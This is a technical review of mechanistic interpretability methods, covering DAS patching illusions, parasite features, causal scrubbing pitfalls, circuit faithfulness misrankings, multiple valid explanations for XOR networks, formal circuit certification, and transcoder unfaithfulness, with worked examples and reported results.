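The same theory gives the largest effect that any one direction can have, ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|), where |w| and |Δ| are the lengths of the two vectors. In this network, that maximum is about 4.16, along a direction close to (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Patching from 3 into 1 along this direction gives an output of about 5.16, although the network outputs 3 when its input is 3. A search that rewarded larger effects would select this direction over both unit 3 and the illusory direction.

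DAS usually trains with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect until the desired output is almost certain. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the consequences in 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, some direction clearly could exceed this effect, and DAS exceeded it in 1,096 of them. Depending on the model, the median effect of DAS was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the input. They then kept the same starting directions and changed only the loss, to a squared error that targeted the effect of replacing the input. The median result was 3.0% away from that target.

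The excess was just as common earlier in the network. Across six smaller models, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations, where a location is one region of the sentence at one layer. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with patching one other region. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. When DAS was trained with squared error to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, its effect was close to that target.

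Much of this excess passes through attention, because a learned patch can make later heads attend to a position they would otherwise give little weight. Holding all attention weights at their unpatched values removed 58% of the total excess, but only about 10% of the total effect of whole-state patching.

These results also affect how to read rankings of methods. The benchmark CausalGym scores methods by the size of their effects. On it, DAS scores a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on the model. DAS is the only method tested there that is trained to produce a larger effect, and the only one that consistently outscores whole-state patching. Its lead is therefore not good evidence that it locates features more accurately.

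Tanyel and Ayvaz also require that patching the whole state at the same place produce the effect, and they count the effect of a learned direction as evidence only up to the size of the whole-state effect. Anyone can check this with a few extra runs, without first knowing whether the direction is genuine. The MLP direction in GPT-2 fails, with an effect of 46.7% compared with −8% for whole-state patching.

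But the condition doesn't settle the older dispute. The illusory direction in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as patching the whole hidden state, so it passes unless the researcher treats units 1 and 2 as a separate component. The effect of the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues validated in several other ways, exceeds its reference (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz point out both cases and say that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction belongs to the feature. The check also measures only net effects, so if a component contained two contributions that cancel, as Wu and colleagues would allow, whole-state patching would show no effect.

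### Parasite features

The illusion in the three-unit network requires one direction that the network ignores and another that it never activates. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) reports that neither is necessary for such an illusion. Denis Sutter had earlier helped prove that unrestricted alignment maps can match any algorithm to any network, and the new paper shows that linear maps can also mislead.

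One thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. It adds a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's outputs stay the same. The experiment then patches from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter", along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. With a large enough shift, the model continues with "are" instead of "is". The patch makes it look as if the model chooses between singular and plural by the subject's gender, which no competent model does.

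A *parasite feature* is a combination of this kind. It joins a *discriminative direction*, which separates the inputs by some property, to a *steering direction*, which controls some aspect of the output, even though the two are unrelated when the model runs normally. The model can regularly use both for other purposes. Makelov's illusion is the special case in which the discriminative direction is disconnected and the steering direction is dormant. Removing the disconnected part would not expose parasite features in general, because they may not have one.

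Sutter and colleagues prove that such combinations exist under fairly mild conditions. Along the discriminative direction, the gap between the two groups of inputs must be large compared with the spread within each group, and pushing the state far enough along the steering direction must reliably set the output. An invertible linear map can then make a patch from one group into the other produce whatever output the steering direction controls. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

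The 45-degree calculation for the three-unit network helps explain the difference. A rotation can transfer at most half of the gap between the groups to the steering direction. For example, if the model represents singular as −1 and plural as +1, with the boundary at 0, and the gender neuron differs by 2 between the prompts, the patch moves the number from −1 to 0, just reaching the boundary. A general linear map has no such limit because it can turn a small difference into a large one.

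In their experiments, they applied a rotation and then a linear map on just two of the coordinates. This made subject gender control verb number in the language model Pythia-1b, while a plain rotation had a weaker effect. As they note, nobody would propose such a feature, so this case is harmless in practice. A researcher could also rule the feature out by running the unpatched model, which uses singular verbs for both men and women.

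Their second case, which is harder to dismiss, involves addition. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 into the tens column, and the benchmark *MIB* treats this carry as a variable that a language model might use. The sum 18 + 11 has no carry, so a patch that transferred only the carry from 18 + 11 to 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Plain rotations had not revealed such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible map made the patch work well at several layers. Llama gets over 99% of these sums right, so its unpatched behavior gives no reason to doubt the result.

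Sutter and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that this feature is a parasite:

- They moved the model's state to many points in the learned plane and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 along the other. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the inputs already lay in the region that produced their own output.
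- Removing the plane from the model's state lowered its accuracy on the sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average.
- The direction that detects a carry could also drive changes in the answer by amounts other than 10, which have nothing to do with carrying.

The first and third points are more persuasive. As the paper acknowledges, models sometimes compensate for missing parts, so a small loss of accuracy does not show that the plane was unused. Llama may also represent the carry in a nonlinear form that no linear map can recover.

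Whole-state patching would expose the gender case, because copying the entire state from one singular subject to another should leave the verb singular. It is little help with the carry, because the desired answer, 81, belongs to neither input, and copying the whole state would bring over far more than the carry. The reference that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend works best when the patched model should give the other input's answer.

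Another possible safeguard is to reject patches that put the network into a state no input would produce. Satchel Grant and colleagues call such states *divergent representations*. As Sutter and colleagues summarize their work, a divergence is harmless if it stays within directions the network ignores and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways. The three-unit network shows why this distinction is necessary. On real inputs its state is always (x, 0, x). Both the good patch on unit 3, which gives (1, 0, 3), and the misleading one, which gives (2, 1, 1), break this pattern, but only the misleading one activates the dormant unit. The safeguard can also miss a parasite feature, because the feature's steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs, and the patched state may then resemble one that those inputs often produce.

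The condition that Sutter and colleagues add to the inference is therefore that the direction separating the inputs and the direction steering the output must be connected in the model's normal computation. This addresses the central problem, but it is difficult to check. They have no general definition of "causally independent" directions, only two signs, either of which they consider sufficient: the properties are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction does not shift the point at which the other changes the output. Someone who could establish directly that the two directions are connected would already know most of what the patch was supposed to reveal.

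## Circuit explanations: wrong and rival explanations that pass the tests

Patching along a direction tests what a network does with one variable, while a circuit explanation covers a whole computation: which components take part, what each of them computes, and what can safely be ignored. Researchers usually test a circuit explanation by disturbing everything that should not matter if it is right, then checking that the model still performs as well as before. If it does, they often conclude that the explanation is correct and that it is the only correct one. Very small networks are enough to refute both inferences.

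### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, turns this kind of test into an algorithm. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph of the proposed explanation, and a mapping from each node of the explanation to a node of the model. The algorithm then swaps as many activations as it can, making only swaps that would be harmless if the hypothesis were true.

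Redwood's example is a model that reads three numbers and outputs true or false. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks the second number in the same way, and component D outputs true if either check succeeds. The third number and a further component, C, are irrelevant. The algorithm works backward from the output:

1. Pick a random input, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its correct label. D should be true here.
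2. Pick a second input on which D should also be true, say (8, 0, 4). On this input, A should be true and B false.
3. To compute A, pick an input whose first number is greater than 3, and take the other two numbers from an unrelated input.
4. To compute B, pick an input whose second number is not greater than 3, and again take the other numbers from an unrelated input.
5. To compute C, use any input at all.
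6. Run D on these activations and compare its output with the label from step 1.

The final output now depends on several inputs that have little in common. If the hypothesis is right, D is still true and the swaps have done no harm. Averaging over many runs gives the *scrubbed loss*. Researchers often report it as the share of loss recovered,

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model),

where L_random is the loss when someone shuffles the labels. A hypothesis that recovers 100% has preserved the model's average performance.

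Redwood swaps in activations from other inputs rather than setting activations to zero or to their average, because the rest of the model may depend on an irrelevant component's usual range of activity even if that activity carries no useful information about the current input. An activation from another input stays within that range but has no connection to the correct answer.

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested causal scrubbing on small graphs they wrote themselves. One graph adds four digits in a fixed order, and they tested 24 hypotheses about that order. The correct hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping the two digits that the graph adds first correctly left the loss unchanged, and the loss rose as the hypotheses got more of the additions wrong. However, this graph always gives the right sum,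 and the method was less reliable on graphs that make mistakes.

### Errors that cancel

Another of their graphs takes a list of numbers as input. The last number is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the others are digits from 0 to 9. The correct answer is the sum of the whole list, but the graph outputs the sum plus 2, so its absolute error is 2 on every input.

Consider the false hypothesis that the graph ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing then replaces that number with the last number of a random other input, which gives four equally likely cases:

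| Original last number | Number swapped in | Output minus correct sum | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 | 4 |

The average error is still 2, and shuffled labels give an error of 6, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though half of the swaps changed the output. Scheurer and colleagues call this *cancellation*, because the swaps help on some inputs and hurt equally on others.

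The cancellation depends on the graph's mistake and on the loss function. Without the offset of 2, the four errors would be 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the average would rise from 0 to 1, exposing the false hypothesis. Using squared instead of absolute error would also expose it, because the average would rise from 4 to 6.

Their other example has the same flaw in a simpler form. The task is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, but the graph just returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. The average error is 0.5 before and after scrubbing. This case is less convincing because shuffled labels also give 0.5, so there is no loss to recover.

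### Letting an adversary choose the swaps

Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, replied in the comments that people should think of the method as deriving a prediction from the hypothesis, namely that all the swaps together will leave average performance unchanged. A false hypothesis can make a true prediction, so passing the test does not prove a hypothesis, though failing it counts against one. Shlegeris regretted presenting the method as a test of hypotheses.

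Shlegeris also suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst, instead of all permitted swaps being made at random. Shlegeris thought this was equivalent to letting the adversary add a second hypothesis that rules out some swaps, then swapping at random among the rest. This works for the XOR graph. The adversary can permit swaps only when the second bit is 0. The graph is always right in those cases, so a swap can only increase the error, and the average error rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

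It does not work for the sum, because random swaps within any group of inputs replace +1 with −1 exactly as often as the reverse, so the errors still cancel. Another commenter described a more aggressive version, in which the adversary picks one replacement and uses it everywhere. Setting every input's last number to +1 raises the average error from 2 to 3, which exposes the false hypothesis. According to one of the post's authors, the drawback is that a worst case probably gives less information than an average about how wrong a hypothesis is.

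Other commenters wanted to compare the model's outputs on each input before and after the swaps, instead of two averages. This would add the missing condition to the inference, since equal averages don't imply equal behavior. The objection was that researchers sometimes want to explain only average performance. A model's outputs may contain random interference, and a good explanation of why the model performs well would fail a test that required reproducing it. One commenter answered that something that makes no difference on average for one set of inputs may matter a great deal for another. Researchers at Redwood had by then started to look at losses on individual inputs.

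Even when individual inputs are compared, the method checks each node only by its input-output behavior, a limitation Redwood acknowledged from the start. If a single node of the explanation is "sorts the list", a model that uses quicksort and one that uses mergesort both pass. To tell them apart, the explanation has to break the sorting into steps, with a node for each.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

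Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, which only requires the better circuit to score higher. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They ran four circuit-discovery methods 30 times each on 14 tasks, four for pretrained language models (including indirect object identification) and ten from InterpBench. They compared circuits of equal size that the same method had found for the same task.

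Their faithfulness score was the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and those of the full model on 100 prompts, with a smaller divergence giving a higher score. They called a circuit "worse" if it matched fewer of the full model's answers on 100 other prompts. For one task, completing a range of years, they counted valid answers instead of matching ones. In both tests, the connections outside the circuit carried activations from other prompts. A pair was *misranked* if the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score.

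| Discovery method | Language-model pairs misranked | Average loss | InterpBench pairs misranked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 7.2% | 0.3 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 2.5% | 0.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 8.4% | 0.3 points |
| Edge SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 16.2% | 0.1 points |

In each misranked pair, the preferred circuit matched fewer answers than the other circuit, and the loss is the average difference in percentage points. The losses are small. Each of the 100 prompts was tested with activations from three others, so for a task with one answer per prompt, one point is three answers out of 300. Many of these pairs may differ only by chance, so the rates of 13% to 24% probably overstate how often the score is actually wrong.

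Mistakes caused much larger losses when the researchers computed faithfulness by replacing activations outside the circuit with zeros. They edited known circuits by swapping some components for others. On the task with years, the zero-based score misranked 53% of the pairs of edited circuits, with an average loss of 26 points. For one InterpBench model, it misranked 72% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an edited one, with an average loss of 61 points. Gupta and colleagues had seen similar disruption when they zeroed components in InterpBench models.

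Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to *context distortion*. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals changes the conditions under which the components work. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits and searched for outside signals whose restoration would reverse the ranking. They succeeded in 96 cases, and the reversal also held on prompts not used in the search. The rankings therefore depend on the replaced signals, but a similar search might also reverse correct rankings, so the result is weaker evidence that restoring signals generally favors the better circuit.

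In this study, a "worse" circuit is one that matches fewer of the model's answers, whether or not it is the true mechanism. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found matched more answers on average than the planted circuit did, and on the tenth they tied. The planted circuit is the true one, so the true circuit is usually the worse one by this measure. The measure is a reasonable way to judge how well a circuit reproduces behavior, but choosing the circuit that scores highest on it would not reliably recover the mechanism.

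### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations satisfy the usual criteria at the same time. To count them all, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched it in two ways.

They first looked for circuits by running every possible one as a separate network, with everything else removed, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each of these by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron. An interpretation had to be *consistent*, meaning that translating a layer's activations into 0s and 1s and then applying the proposed gates gave the same result as running the network and translating afterwards. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in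 total.

A neuron can have several interpretations, depending on which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron outputs (A + B)/2 for input bits A and B, so its activation is 0, ½ or 1. It computes OR if activations above ¼ count as 1, and AND if only those above ¾ do. Each interpretation remains possible if the later neurons can be assigned gates consistent with it, and the number of combinations multiplies with every neuron.

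In the second search, they started from an algorithm and looked for places where the network might implement it. They tested two:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

The two algorithms have different intermediate values. For example, when both bits are 1, "A OR B" is 1 in the first algorithm, while both intermediate values in the second are 0. The criterion was an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, as for InterpBench's planted circuits. They found 159 ways to satisfy it, including some for each algorithm.

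This refutes the claim that only one explanation can meet these criteria. The number of serious rivals is less clear. Running a circuit alone doesn't show how much the full network relies on it, as Wang and colleagues' two identical circuits illustrate. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that hardly matters. The 159 matches are harder to discount because they come from interventions on the full network.

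As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations increased from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second, excluding networks in which the searches found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. But networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models perform far more than four tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than their size suggests.

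Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network, with two layers of 128 neurons followed by three small ones, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone that reproduced the output. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers could continue into each of these circuits, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

Testing on more inputs may not settle which circuit is right. In 2026, other researchers enumerated the subcircuits of an even smaller XOR network, with two neurons in each of its two hidden layers, and again found several that worked perfectly. They then added noise to the inputs and tried values far outside the training range, such as 10 instead of 1. When the network had been trained with noise, its two best subcircuits remained almost indistinguishable. When it had been trained without noise, one subcircuit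 was more robust to noise and another did better on the unusual values.

An explanation may not need to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Similarly, an explanation that lets people predict and control a network may be good enough for many purposes. But explanations that agree on the tested inputs can disagree elsewhere, so someone who wants to know what a network will do on untested inputs needs more evidence than that agreement.

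### Many circuits, one mechanism

Others accept that there are many circuits but doubt that they are different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by word frequency and added a mixed control set. They ran ACDC three times per set on each of five Pythia language models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and obtained 75 circuits.

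The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger, which made them look specialized. But connections that ACDC had found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Patching activations from one band into another showed that the model's internal representations were interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC draws from a set of equivalent circuits, and that small differences in the input affect which one it returns.

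Failing to find differences is informative only if the tests can detect them. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorized answer. In six of these models, they knocked out components directly and confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components. Their tests then detected this difference. Their transfer test on the Pythia models could still miss an advantage of one or two percentage points. They also did not look for specialization at particular token positions or among the features inside a component.

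This is a good answer to anyone who infers different mechanisms from different sets of connections. It doesn't address Méloux and colleagues' more troubling finding that a *single* circuit can have hundreds of interpretations. Several explanations might therefore still fit the shared core.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests whether two models share the same interpretation, without choosing what that interpretation is. Its algorithm makes variants of each model by changing components outside the relevant circuit, on the assumption that this leaves the interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The score is 1 if neither is closer more often than chance, and 0 if the model's own variant is always closer.

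The paper tests the algorithm on networks built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Six handwritten programs do this, four by sorting the list and two by counting. The researchers trained 100 networks to implement each program, using the method behind InterpBench. Pairs of networks with the same program had high scores. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, but pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

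The paper then turns to indirect object identification in pretrained models, where earlier research had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with the earlier research, but the families also differ in training data and other respects, so a measure that only distinguished model families would have produced a similar result. The algorithm also requires specifying which components are outside the circuit, so if several circuits are equally good, the choice between them could affect the score.

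### Circuits certified over a range of patches

All of these tests use a limited number of inputs and patches. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces these samples with proofs, using a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output stays within certain bounds for every input in a continuous region.

They define a circuit C as *patching-robust* if, for each reference input x and every set of activations α that the components outside C could have on some input in a region Z,

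‖ C's output on x with the other components set to α − the full network's output on x ‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is a chosen tolerance. A verifier normally examines one network, so they join the circuit and the full network into a single larger one. The full network runs on an input from Z and passes its activations for α to the copy of the circuit, which runs on x. The verifier then either proves that the copy's output never strays too far or fails to do so. A similar construction certifies a circuit for every input near the reference inputs, with the other components held constant.

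To find a circuit, their algorithm starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can certify what is left. They compared the results with circuits found by patching with zeros or averages:

| Image dataset | Zero patching: robust | Mean patching: robust | Certified: robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% |
| MNIST (digits) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% |
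| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% |

The 100% follows from the method, since the algorithm never accepts a circuit it can't certify. The informative result is that about half of the ordinary circuits failed once the patches could vary continuously. Certification did not require larger circuits. On CIFAR-10, all three methods kept about 65 of the network's filters. But certifying a circuit took about 90 minutes on average, compared with a tenth of a second for zero patching, and Hadad and colleagues say verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

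The guarantee covers the chosen reference inputs, region and tolerance. It does not extend to what the components compute, and it doesn't make the circuit unique. One of the paper's own examples, a network that combines six nodes by XOR, illustrates the second limit:

x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₂) = x₂

The first node alone gives x₂. The second and fourth nodes together also give x₂, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. These two circuits share no nodes, and neither contains a smaller circuit that works. Both match the full network on every input.

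Patching does not distinguish between the two circuits if all the patches come from the same input, because the nodes outside each circuit then combine to 0 whatever that input is. If every outside node can take its value from a different input, both circuits fail, and a circuit passes only if it contains all of the first five nodes. Whether there is one explanation or several therefore depends on which patches the test allows. Redwood faced the same choice when designing causal scrubbing, and used one random input for all the irrelevant nodes that feed into the same component.

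### Solvers that return a counterexample

Proof methods can also check what a circuit computes. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses a short program as the proposed explanation, and a solver searches a declared set of inputs for one on which the circuit and the program make different decisions. If no such input exists, the explanation is correct for the whole set. Otherwise, the solver returns the input as a counterexample, so the researcher doesn't have to invent one.

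Somani checks three other properties as well. Every connection in the circuit must affect the decision on at least one input, changes that are irrelevant to the task must not affect it, and it must survive small changes to the final activation vector. The last property covers infinitely many cases, but without a final normalization step it reduces to simple arithmetic. Let m be the difference between the scores of the correct token and a competitor, and let u and v be the vectors from which the model computes those scores. The decision is safe against any change of up to ε in each coordinate if

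m > ε · Σ |uᵢ − vᵢ|.

The largest example is a model the size of GPT-2 Small that must close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. Somani verified all four properties of a circuit with three connections on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Running all of these prompts could also have checked the decisions, so the solver's main contribution here is the guarantee about small changes to the activations.

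To make the proof possible, Somani removed the model's layer normalization and replaced attention heads with written programs. The proof therefore applies to this considerably altered model. In smaller models, further training after such a replacement restored performance, but partly by bypassing the new program. For the large model, Somani trained only a few weights that have no effect when the program is disabled, so training could not create a new way to bypass it.

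Other circuits were much harder to isolate. Choosing the right closing bracket requires the same algorithm as choosing the right quotation mark, but the only exact circuit Somani extracted for brackets kept all 144 attention heads. Smaller circuits were nearly always right and would have looked acceptable in a test based on averages.

### How many examples certification needs

Testing with examples instead of a solver can require an enormous number of them, as Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (May 2026) proved in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. They study threshold circuits, networks of gates that each output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold. A *certificate* for a function is a set of labeled examples that rules out every other function the allowed circuits can compute.

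Some functions have small certificates when circuits are limited to s gates. But if one more gate is allowed, every function that s gates can compute in at least two layers needs a certificate of at least 2ᵗ examples, where t can be any number up to the number of input bits, n.

The proof builds a family of 2ᵗ "deceivers", one for each possible pattern of t chosen input bits. In each deceiver, the extra gate detects the pattern and forces a fixed output that is sometimes wrong. On all other inputs, the circuit behaves as before. No two deceivers make a mistake on the same input, so one example can rule out at most one deceiver, and ruling out all of them takes at least 2ᵗ examples. When t = n, the only certificate is the complete list of inputs, which for 20 bits means 1,048,576 examples.

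The same holds for an idealized transformer, where one extra attention head in the last layer and six extra residual stream dimensions are enough to build the deceivers. The number of examples stays exponential even if the model is allowed a number of mistakes that grows polynomially with n. It can fall if the model is allowed to be wrong on a fixed share of inputs, but with 40-bit inputs, a 1% share is about 11 billion mistakes.

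This result shows that deceivers are possible, but it doesn't imply that ordinary training produces them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis did find milder cases in transformers trained to recognize correct additions. Some models passed extensive checks without an error but failed on a larger test set, and different models often failed on different inputs.

The theorem also applies only to tests that use just the network's inputs and outputs. Someone who examines the network's internals might notice the extra gate or head, so the theorem doesn't rule out certifying a network by studying its mechanism. It does apply when researchers support an explanation only by showing that its outputs match the network's on a sample of inputs. They can still get a guarantee by limiting the claim to a set of inputs small enough to check completely, as Somani did with 1,280 prompts.

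## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders on networks whose features are known

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a second network to describe the first in terms of learned features, and interpret those features instead. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) approximates an activation vector as a sum of learned directions with different strengths, nearly all of which are 0 on any one input. A *transcoder* has the same structure, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer when researchers trace a circuit. The learned units of both are called *latents*.

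Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are trained to have low error and few active latents. If the latents also respond to things people can name, researchers usually infer that the network represents those things or, for a transcoder, computes with them. But the training objective contains no information about which features the network uses, so this inference needs to be tested on networks whose features are known.

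### A transcoder that memorizes a repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a layer that outputs the absolute value of every coordinate of its input. Two units per coordinate do this exactly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ),

where ReLU(u) is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. In the training data, each coordinate was either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer found the two units per coordinate without difficulty.

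Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra unit, which adds

p · ReLU(λp·x − b)

to the output. Suppose that λ = 1 and b = 2. When x is p, p·x is 3, so the unit's activation is 3 − 2 = 1 and it outputs p, which is the correct answer. The real layer needs three active units for this input, one for each coordinate that equals 1. In the transcoder, the corresponding three units shift so that they stay silent at p, and the new unit replaces them. The sparsity penalty therefore counts one active unit instead of three.

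Training on other inputs does little to remove the new unit, because the unit is active only when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ exceeds 2. Even when all three coordinates are random numbers rather than 0, this happens only 1 time in 48.

At p, the transcoder is accurate and sparse, and the new unit is easy to describe as a detector for p. Someone interpreting that unit would conclude that the layer had memorized p, but only the transcoder had. This refutes the claim that an accurate, sparse and readable transcoder must use the layer's mechanism. Olah found that whether the unit appeared depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

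Olah worries less about this problem in SAEs than in transcoders, because an SAE only describes what the activations contain, and several descriptions can be valid. A transcoder is meant to represent the network's computation, and if its computation differs from the network's, the two may give different results on new inputs.

### Matching the Jacobian

The layer and the memorizing unit agree at p but not near it. If x₃ falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer outputs 1, 1 and 0.9 in the first three coordinates. The memorizing unit's activation falls to 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, so it outputs 0.9 in all three. The *Jacobian*, a matrix of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input, captures this difference. At p, the entries for the first three coordinates are:

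```
True layer      Transcoder
1 0 0           1 1 1
0 1 0           1 1 1
0 0 1           1 1 1
```

Olah's remedy, *Jacobian matching*, adds a penalty for the difference between the two matrices:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices' entries. Six entries differ by 1 here, so the penalty is 6. Computing the whole matrix for a large layer would take a lot of computation, but the penalty can be estimated by multiplying both matrices by the same random vector and comparing the results. If each of the vector's three entries is randomly 1 or -1, the squared difference here is 12 when all three signs agree and 4 otherwise, which averages to 6.

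With this penalty, the memorizing unit disappeared, although the units for the first three coordinates were still slightly off. The remedy is a case of lemma incorporation. The original inference assumed that two mechanisms with the same outputs on the training data are the same, and Jacobian matching adds the condition that their outputs also change in the same way when the input changes slightly. Anyone can check this condition without knowing the layer's features.

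But a transcoder can partly get around the penalty by learning units with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active and so add little to the loss, but change the Jacobian a great deal. Superposition causes another problem. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features, activating that feature produces one large effect in the Jacobian and nine small, unrelated ones. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would have to reproduce those too. Olah therefore wants a closer match but not a perfect one, which leaves open how close it should be.

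### Transcoders on language models

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a latent a *neuron feature* if its input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron in the original layer. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of latents but accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activations.

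Most of the agreement between a transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's came from neuron features. The other latents matched the layer's Jacobian poorly and depended heavily on the random seed. In a transcoder with about 32,000 latents, 94% of the neuron features had a close match in a second training run, compared with about 9% of the other latents. The difference is less clear in very wide transcoders. With about a million latents, roughly half of the latents that recurred were not neuron features, so the paper's statement that only neuron features recur is too strong.

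These results fit Olah's concern, but the Jacobian test somewhat favors neuron features. An MLP layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a latent that copies a neuron reproduces one of those terms. The other latents may still accurately represent something in the layer's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents and neurons that detect 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the chosen latent responded to the phrase in the text that activated it most strongly, while almost none of the chosen neurons did.

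Researchers already partly knew how one trained model, GPT-2 Small, continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Certain MLP neurons promote years later than the first one and suppress earlier years. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used transcoders that predict the outputs of several layers at once, and found relevant latents that split the computation differently from these neurons. One promotes years above about 60 regardless of the starting year, so it can favor 62 even when the starting year is 90. Another is active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promotes years from about 10 to 30. Together, these latents could produce a correct comparison, but they are not the units that GPT-2 uses. Goodfire chose them by their effects on the 1711 prompt alone, which may have favored latents specialized for starting years near 11.

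### Planting features in artificial data

An SAE is trained only on vectors, so researchers can test one without building a network. They choose random directions as features, then make each vector by randomly selecting which features are active and adding their directions together with varying strengths. The linear representation hypothesis is then true by construction. Researchers usually score recovery by the cosine similarity between a feature direction and the closest latent direction.

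In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and sparsity target. The four types they tested differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps the K strongest latents on every input, BatchTopK applies one limit across many inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs also have to reconstruct the activation from smaller, nested sets of latents.

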